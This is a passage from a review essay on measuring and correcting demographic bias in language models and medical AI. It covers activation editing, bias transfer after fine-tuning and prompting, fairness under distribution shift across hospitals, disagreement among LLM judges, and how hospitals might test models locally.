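Training adjusts the subspace until the swap produces the target answer as often as possible. If training succeeds, the swap changes the race suggested by the name but not the grades. In Gemma, swapping the best subspace produced the target answer in 85% of test pairs for admissions and 84% for hiring. The researchers made the swap at a single layer, on the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

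To reduce bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values inside the subspace with an average over applicants of all races. Gemma's bias score fell by 57% in admissions (from 13.54 to 5.75) and by 37% in hiring (from 8.55 to 5.31). Its acceptance rate in admissions rose by only 5 points, so the lower score there did not come from accepting or rejecting everyone.

Deleting the subspace was less reliable. It reduced the admissions score to 2.60 but made Gemma reject every applicant in the hiring task. As in Karvonen and Marks's preliminary tests, setting activations along the bias directions to an average value was safer than setting them to zero.

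LLaMA's results were weaker. In admissions, averaging reduced its score from 14.20 to 9.58, but the model then favoured White applicants, whose acceptance rate had previously been the lowest. In hiring, averaging made the bias worse. The acceptance rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 20%, while the rate for White applicants rose from 50% to 85%.

Nguyen and Tan then tested whether deleting Gemma's admissions subspace also reduced bias in other decisions. In hiring, it reduced the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. But deleting a random subspace of the same size reduced the score to 3.95, with a similar effect on the acceptance rate, so much of the reduction was not specific to the admissions subspace.

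Editing the subspace failed when the applicant's details appeared as a bulleted list instead of sentences. The bias score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but only because the acceptance rate dropped from 41% to about 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced the score from 22.32 to 4.83. Averaging all of the layer's activations did almost as well, so limiting the edit to the subspace added little.

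A subspace learned from bulleted lists did reduce bias in sentences, from 10.94 to 6.44, although the reverse failed. The researchers had no explanation for this difference.

### Why the two edits transferred differently

The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether an edit made for one setting works in another, but their methods differ in almost every part.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
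| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of models edited | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion parameters |
| Part edited | 500 or 1,000 dimensions | One direction each for race and gender |
| Place edited | One layer, last word piece | Every layer, every word piece |
| Source of the edit | The model's decisions in one task | Average activations in many synthetic scenarios |
| Transfer tested | Other task, list format, stated race | Real résumés, company details, colleges |

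No experiment has changed these one at a time, so any explanation is partly a guess. The size of the edit seems to me the most likely cause. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions at each layer, so a 500-dimensional subspace covers about a quarter of them, far more than a single direction, and probably holds information about much more than race. Those dimensions were selected in training because they changed answers to one kind of prompt, at the point where the model was about to answer. They may therefore contain information about how that prompt leads to a "yes" or "no", which would explain why Gemma rejected almost everyone when the format changed.

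Where an edit is made could also matter. If it changes only one layer at the last word piece, later layers can still use the applicant's name from earlier in the prompt. Editing every layer and word piece prevents this. But editing more layers isn't always enough. For example, removing sparse-autoencoder features for race from five layers did not reduce the racial gap in clinical notes.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a direction can pick up incidental differences between the texts used to find it, such as topic or writing style. If a developer compared real notes about Black and White patients, the direction would probably include differences in diagnosis, clinic and tone. Synthetic scenarios in which only the person's identity changes avoid most of this problem.

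The effect of model size is harder to judge. The larger models may represent race more consistently, but neither study applied the same edit to both small and large models.

Karvonen and Marks's tests also covered less varied tasks, since all of them asked whether to interview someone for an IT job. Their result is good evidence that an edit can keep working when the details of a hiring prompt change. It doesn't show that the same directions would work for triage or diagnosis, and Nguyen and Tan's failure with bulleted lists is a reason to test changes in format too.

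### What editing costs

Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to measure the effect on general ability. Scores fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. The first two losses are negligible, but the last could matter.

The edit can also change how strict a model is with everyone. In the realistic hiring test, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. The paper attributes such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a rise of 13.5 points. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower group's rate to match the higher increases the average by only 6 points. In a hospital, a similar shift could mean many more admissions or prescriptions, even if every group received them equally often.

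Editing also requires access to the weights, so the researchers could not try it on GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the companies that run these closed models could. Each new model needs its own directions, because the same position in two models' activations doesn't have the same meaning. The directions in this study covered only Black and White applicants and only men and women.

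In medicine, the more serious risk is that the edit removes information the model should use, such as a patient's sex. Suppose a model gives a woman a 50% chance of depression and a man with identical symptoms a 33% chance, a twofold difference in odds that matches the difference in prevalence described earlier. If an edit moved both to the midpoint in log-odds, each would get about 41%. The model would pass a counterfactual test, but its estimate would be too low for the woman and too high for the man. MMLU might not reveal the problem, because few of its questions depend on a patient's sex.

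A stronger edit can increase this risk, but a weaker one can leave the attribute in place. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared several ways of converting activations in Llama-2-7B from one gender to the other. After a simple edit that matched the groups' averages, newly trained probes identified the original gender 93.8% of the time, up from 78.1% before the edit. The paper's own method reduced this to 63.3%, but it also reduced how often probes identified the person's profession, from 56.2% to 49.5%. Karvonen and Marks's method moves both genders to a midpoint instead, so these figures don't apply directly to it.

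An instruction can allow exceptions. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) instructs models to ignore a patient's background "unless clinically relevant". The model must then decide what is relevant, but that judgment may be what was biased in the first place. A fixed edit to the activations doesn't assess relevance, so people have to decide when to use it.

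A hospital could, for example, edit the model's representation of race but not sex, and switch the edit off for tasks where clinicians have agreed in advance that race matters. It would also need test cases where changing the patient's sex should not change the answer, and others where it should, such as abdominal pain that could be caused by a pregnancy. If an edited model gives the same answer for both patients in the second set, it has lost information needed to answer correctly.

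## Whether findings and corrections carry over to new domains, datasets and models

Karvonen and Marks's edit kept working when the details of a hiring prompt changed, while Nguyen and Tan's failed when sentences became a bulleted list. Researchers discuss both results as "transfer", but the word covers several questions with different answers. Does bias in a general model persist after the model is adapted to a task? Does a model that is fair in one hospital stay fair in another? Do results from one kind of recording hold for another? Would an audit give the same result with a different judge or model?

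### From a general model to an adapted one

According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes learned in pretraining reappear as unfair decisions after a model is adapted to a task. If this is right, the developer of a psychiatric model should start with a fair general model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the hypothesis by altering a pretrained model's bias and checking whether its bias after fine-tuning also changed.

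In one study, researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly RoBERTa associated each of 28 occupations with "she" or "he". Afterwards, they compared how often it recognised the occupation in biographies that had originally used each pronoun. The two measures had a correlation of 0.43. For a second task, detecting toxic comments, the correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning was 0.59.

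The experiments suggest that most of these correlations come from the fine-tuning data rather than from bias carried over from pretraining. A copy of RoBERTa fine-tuned from random weights had biases across occupations that correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained version. Removing gender from RoBERTa's word representations reduced its bias before fine-tuning but not after. The fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". The share of "she" biographies for each occupation in the fine-tuning data predicted the final bias much better than RoBERTa's original associations did.

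Pretraining still mattered for toxic comment classification. Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data hardly changed the pretrained model's biases (a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones), and the model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Without pretraining, the same deletion left biases almost uncorrelated with the original ones (0.09). Balancing the numbers of "she" and "he" biographies also had almost no effect on the pretrained model. Fine-tuning data can therefore be the main source of a bias even though simple changes to that data don't remove it.

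According to Steed and colleagues, Jin and Barbieri (2021) showed in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that an extra round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias can also reduce it in later tasks.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study, found that gender bias about occupations largely carried over to prompting in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The models had to decide who "she" was in sentences such as "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late". For each of 40 occupations, the bias score was the difference between how often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she". The study calculated the scores once from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation of the text, and once from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The two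 sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. On questions adapted from BBQ, the lowest correlation for each category ranged from 0.99 for socioeconomic status to 0.42 for nationality, with 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion.

A correlation of 0.94 doesn't mean the bias stayed the same size, because halving every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points with the prompt in Llama 3 70B, but hardly changed in Falcon (29.5 and 28.2). The paper lists identical multiple-choice results for Mistral and Llama 3 8B in all eight columns of its table, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error. The occupations were also chosen because they are stereotyped, which makes a high correlation easier to get. If the scores form a "male" cluster and a "female" cluster, two tests will correlate strongly even if they only agree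 on which occupations belong to each cluster.

The Apple team then tried prompts meant to remove the bias. Asking for fairness had little effect. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), reports that asking Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality lowered its average bias from 27.8 to 25.8 points, and that telling it to embrace misogyny raised the average to 32.8. Two other methods had more effect. One replaced the original terms with neutral placeholders before asking again with the original wording. The other put reversed stereotypes before the question, such as a statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table gives the correlation between the bias without a task prompt and the bias with each version of the prompt.

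| Model | Ordinary prompt | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

In Llama 3 8B, the placeholders cut the average bias to 5.7 points, but accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.3%. In the other three models, they left the pattern of bias largely unchanged. Reversed stereotypes produced negative correlations in three models, so those models now tended to be biased in the opposite direction. A developer who had tested either method only on Llama 3 8B would have badly misjudged its effect on Falcon.

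Bias in a pretrained model probably carries over more closely under prompting than under fine-tuning because prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The Apple study put nearly the same question to the same network twice, so a strong correlation is not surprising. Fine-tuning changes the weights to fit labelled examples, which contain associations of their own. Steed and colleagues also compared two different measures, pronoun probabilities and recognition rates, which would lower the correlation even if the underlying bias had not changed.

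Changing a model's weights does not necessarily erase a bias. Sivakumar and colleagues compared bias in Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, general fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. I think task data overwrite a model's associations when the data have a strong pattern of their own, but no experiment has tested this directly. The Apple team claims only a correlation, not that pretraining causes the later bias.

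Neither study used clinical text, and all of the models are old, so any advice for hospitals is tentative. A hospital that only prompts a general model has good reason to look at bias tests of that model on similar tasks, but one that fine-tunes a model on its own notes should worry about bias in the notes at least as much as bias in the original model.

### From one hospital to another

Models are often used on data that differ from the data their developers trained or tested them on, which researchers call distribution shift. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, studied how this shift affects fairness. They trained 3,456 X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Boston, using ordinary training and five other methods, including resampling and adversarial training. They tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain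 and Vietnam.

On the Boston data, models trained the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the corrected models closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

Accuracy carried over to the other datasets much better than fairness did. Models that ranked patients well in Boston usually did so elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of finding and demographic attribute, the correlation between the models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere was at least 0.5 in eight, weakly positive in three and negative in five. It ranged from 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs to −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. Where the correlation is negative, a hospital that picks the model that was fairest in Boston will tend to get one of the less fair models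 for its own patients.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model using only the original data. Across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute, models whose activations revealed least about patients' groups had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than models with the smallest gaps in Boston. This is a useful lead, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests, because the team probably counted random resamples as separate evidence.

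The paper also shows how to break down a gap that appears after a move. For women and men, it is simply

new gap = old gap + change for women − change for men

In one example, the team trained a model on CheXpert, from Stanford, to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, then tested it on MIMIC-CXR. A false positive here means that the model called an ill patient healthy. The false-positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the move widened the gap by 3.1 points if women's rate was already the higher. The paper gives the original gap as −0.1 and the new one as 3.2. Apart from rounding, these figures fit together only if the minus sign means that women's rate was slightly higher to begin with:

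0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2

The model was almost perfectly fair at Stanford, so testing its fairness there would not have revealed the gap that appeared later. Nearly all of that gap arose because moving the model affected groups unequally.

This breakdown shows who was harmed but not why, though the threshold may be part of the reason. The team chose a threshold for each dataset to maximise F1, which depends on how common a label is, and "no finding" applied to 10% of the CheXpert images and 40% of the MIMIC-CXR images. Resetting the threshold could help if it caused the increase, but might not be enough if women's X-rays differ more between the two hospitals than men's do.

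### Why the kind of shift matters

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what had changed between two sites. They trained their first model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service, and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US data and 12.86 in the Colombian data.

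Patients at two sites can differ in age and sex. Even at the same age and sex, they can have different conditions, and the same condition can look different in the images. To separate these effects, the team tested the factors in order, weighting the cases so that the two datasets matched on the earlier factors before checking whether the next one still differed. For example, they matched age, sex and diagnosis before comparing the images.

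The patients, diagnoses and images all differed between the US and Colombian data. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US. After matching on age and sex, three of 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency. The images also differed after matching on diagnosis. For example, among women over 65 with one common type of growth, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia.

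If patients from the same group with the same true diagnosis have similar records at two sites, a model with a fixed threshold will have the same detection and false-alarm rates at both, even if the illness is more common at one. Its equalized odds gap will therefore carry over. But depressed patients on a psychiatric ward are usually more severely ill than those in general practice, so their notes will differ. A model's detection rates on the ward are then a poor guide to its rates in general practice, and the rates may change by different amounts for women and men, which would change the gap.

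A correction that reduces bias in one setting can increase it in another. The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on 80% of 17,641 patients from general medical, surgical and trauma units, then tested it on other patients from those units and on patients from cardiac units in the same hospital. Before the correction, accuracy differed by up to about 7 points between age groups in both sets of units. Adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates by age reduced this gap to 0.8 points in the general units but raised it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

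The model's original errors help explain this failure. In the general units, the model performed worst for patients aged 45 to 64, among others, but in the cardiac units it performed better for them than for other age groups. A correction that favoured them would help in the general units but add to their existing advantage in the cardiac units. Separate thresholds for each racial group in a psychiatric model could fail in the same way.

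Mathematics can limit how bad such a change could be. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive worst-case limits for any change up to a given size. In one version, the gap can grow no faster than a known rate L for each unit of shift in a group's data, and that group's data shift by at most B. Then

new gap ≤ old gap + the sum of L × B over the groups

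Suppose the gap is now 2 points, L is 30 points per unit of shift for both groups, and the data can shift by up to 0.10 for one group and 0.05 for the other. The new gap can't exceed 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 points. If a gap that large would be unacceptable, the hospital has a reason to test the model before using it. But hospitals rarely know how far the data can shift (B) before they have local data, and once they have labelled local data, they can measure the gap directly.

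In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) show that the pattern of bias can change along with its size. They trained models on images from the ISIC archive, using seven mixtures of patients from all male to all female. They tested each model on a balanced set from the same archive, on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil and on about 1,000 images from Italy. The Italian images, like the ISIC images, were taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument.

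Performance fell on both outside datasets, and fell further on the Brazilian smartphone photographs than on the Italian images. Models trained mostly on men did clearly better for men on ISIC, but on the Italian images results for men and women were much closer whatever the training mixture. An adversarially trained model whose training data included only women performed equally well for both sexes on ISIC but better for women on the Brazilian photographs. Performance generally declined with age on ISIC, while on the Brazilian photographs the main difference was between patients up to 50 and the older groups, which had similar results.

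The researchers repeated each experiment with five random splits and ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise. The narrower gap on the Italian images isn't clearly an improvement, because the models also performed worse on those images overall.

### From one kind of recording to another

In mental health, the recording setting can change how people behave as well as how they look or sound. The video study by Bilalpur and colleagues, which compared hand-designed facial measures with features learned by a network, used 135 interviews between 50 patients and their clinicians, and recordings of 148 mothers discussing a problem with their adolescent children. The researchers trained classifiers in each setting and tested them in both. The table shows balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance.

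| Features | Mothers only | Patients only | Trained on mothers, tested on patients | Trained on patients, tested on mothers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned by a network | 59.7% | 58.3% | 45.2% | 47.7% |
| Facial muscle movements | 60.3% | 62.1% | 53.6% | 54.4% |
| Face and head motion | 47.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Both hand-designed sets | 62.3% | 63.4% | 50.0% | 50.5% |

The classifiers were weak before the switch, and none did much better than guessing after it. The face-and-head classifier trained on patients appears to have labelled every mother as depressed, judging by its other scores.

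Differences between the two datasets' labels may explain as much of this as differences in behaviour. The depressed mothers had a history of treatment and current or recent symptoms, while the other mothers had never been treated for depression. The patients had all started with a diagnosis of depression, so the "not depressed" interviews came from people whose symptoms had fallen below a cut-off. A classifier trained on the patients therefore learned to distinguish more severe symptoms from milder ones among people in treatment, rather than people with a history of depression from people without one. The datasets also differed in their cameras, conversations and participants' sex, and the study can't separate these causes.

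Conclusions about fairness also depended on the setting. The study's equalized odds ratios compare White with non-White participants, and 1 is ideal. Among mothers, the network's features scored 0.73 and facial muscle movements 0.65. Among patients, the order reversed, with 0.54 for the network and 0.87 for muscle movements. These numbers rest on only 20 non-White mothers and seven non-White patients, so the reversal could easily be chance. (The paper's conclusion also swaps the two settings when it summarises the fairness results. Its table and discussion agree with each other.)

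The researchers didn't measure fairness after moving a classifier from one setting to the other, though with accuracy this low, the result would have meant little. Chiang and colleagues also tested interviews and coaching sessions separately. So there is still no good evidence on whether a mental-health model that works in two settings is equally fair in both.

### Whether another judge would agree

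Many audits use a language model as a judge because it is impractical for people to read tens of thousands of free-text answers. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of judge matters. The study generated mental-health questions from simulated patients who differed in gender, race, medical history and writing style. Three small models, including MedGemma 4B, wrote 29,256 answers. Three judges (a Llama 3 model, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 13B) then classified each answer by whether it recommended managing the problem at home, seeking medical care, or getting tests or a specialist.

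The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One common standard for human raters is at least 0.60. The judges averaged 0.118, and the highest kappa for any pair on any question was 0.48.

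Percentage agreement alone would have hidden the problem. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.6% of answers about tests and specialists, but their kappa was zero. This can happen if one judge always answers "no" and the other does so 97.6% of the time, because the first judge's labels then don't help predict which answers the second will mark "yes".

The choice of judge could also reverse a significant finding. Two groups of patients wrote at an eighth-grade level, one with few details and the other with careful details. According to OLMo's labels, the model recommended medical care more often to the patients who gave few details, but according to Qwen's labels for the same answers, it recommended care to them less often. Both differences were statistically significant. A significance test can show that a difference is unlikely to come from random variation in one judge's labels, but not that those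 labels are correct.

None of the judges found significant differences in these recommendations by gender or race. This is only limited evidence of fairness, because a judge's mistakes can hide a real gap. Suppose a model recommends care to 60% of one group and 50% of another, and the judge mislabels 30% of answers at random. The measured rates would be 54% and 50%, so a 10-point gap would appear as 4 points. The team had also removed answers that were too similar to the others in their matched set, so the remaining answers don't show how often a patient's identity changes the advice.

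These judges are small and out of date, and stronger ones may agree more. But agreement between two judges wouldn't prove that either is correct, and the study had no clinicians' labels for comparison. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. A sample labelled by clinicians would be a better check. Where possible, testers can avoid the problem by asking the model for a diagnosis or a rating that needs no interpretation, as McCalla and colleagues did.

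### Testing a model where it will be used

No published study appears to have tested whether bias corrections that worked in hiring or general medicine also work for psychiatric decisions, or whether findings about bias carry over. A model that treats names equally in job applications might not do so in psychiatric notes. Llama 3.3 70B's results differed between eating disorders and pain, which is a reason to doubt that findings carry over even between two medical tasks.

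A researcher could run a first test without much difficulty by calculating editing directions for an open-weight model from hiring scenarios, then running the edited model on McCalla and colleagues' eating-disorder cases. The test would check whether the racial gap shrinks and whether the model still diagnoses the clear cases correctly.

Until such tests exist, a hospital has to check the model on its own patients. The test cases should come from the clinic that will use the model and include borderline ones. They should contain the demographic cues that staff and patients produce in practice, because testing with names, labels or dialect can give opposite results.

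The hospital should check thresholds for each group on its own data, even if the developer has already equalised them. It should also compare the model with and without any bias correction, because the intensive-care example shows that a correction can help in one unit and do harm in another. These checks need more patients than many clinics have. If a model misses 20% of ill patients, estimating the gap between two groups to within 3 points requires about 1,400 ill patients in each group. A single clinic may be able to rule out only large gaps, and would have to pool results with similar clinics to detect a gap as small as the 3.2 points in the X-ray example.

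The test has to use the exact model version, prompt, examples and temperature that staff will use, with repeated runs to measure how often the same input gives a different answer. An update from the model's supplier, a reworded prompt or a new template for clinical notes can invalidate the result, so the hospital should keep the test cases and rerun them after every change of this kind. Schrouff and colleagues suggest first running a model alongside normal care without letting it influence decisions, so that the hospital knows the local error rates before relying on the model. They also recommend continued monitoring, as do Yang and colleagues, because a hospital's patients and practices can change even if the model stays the same.
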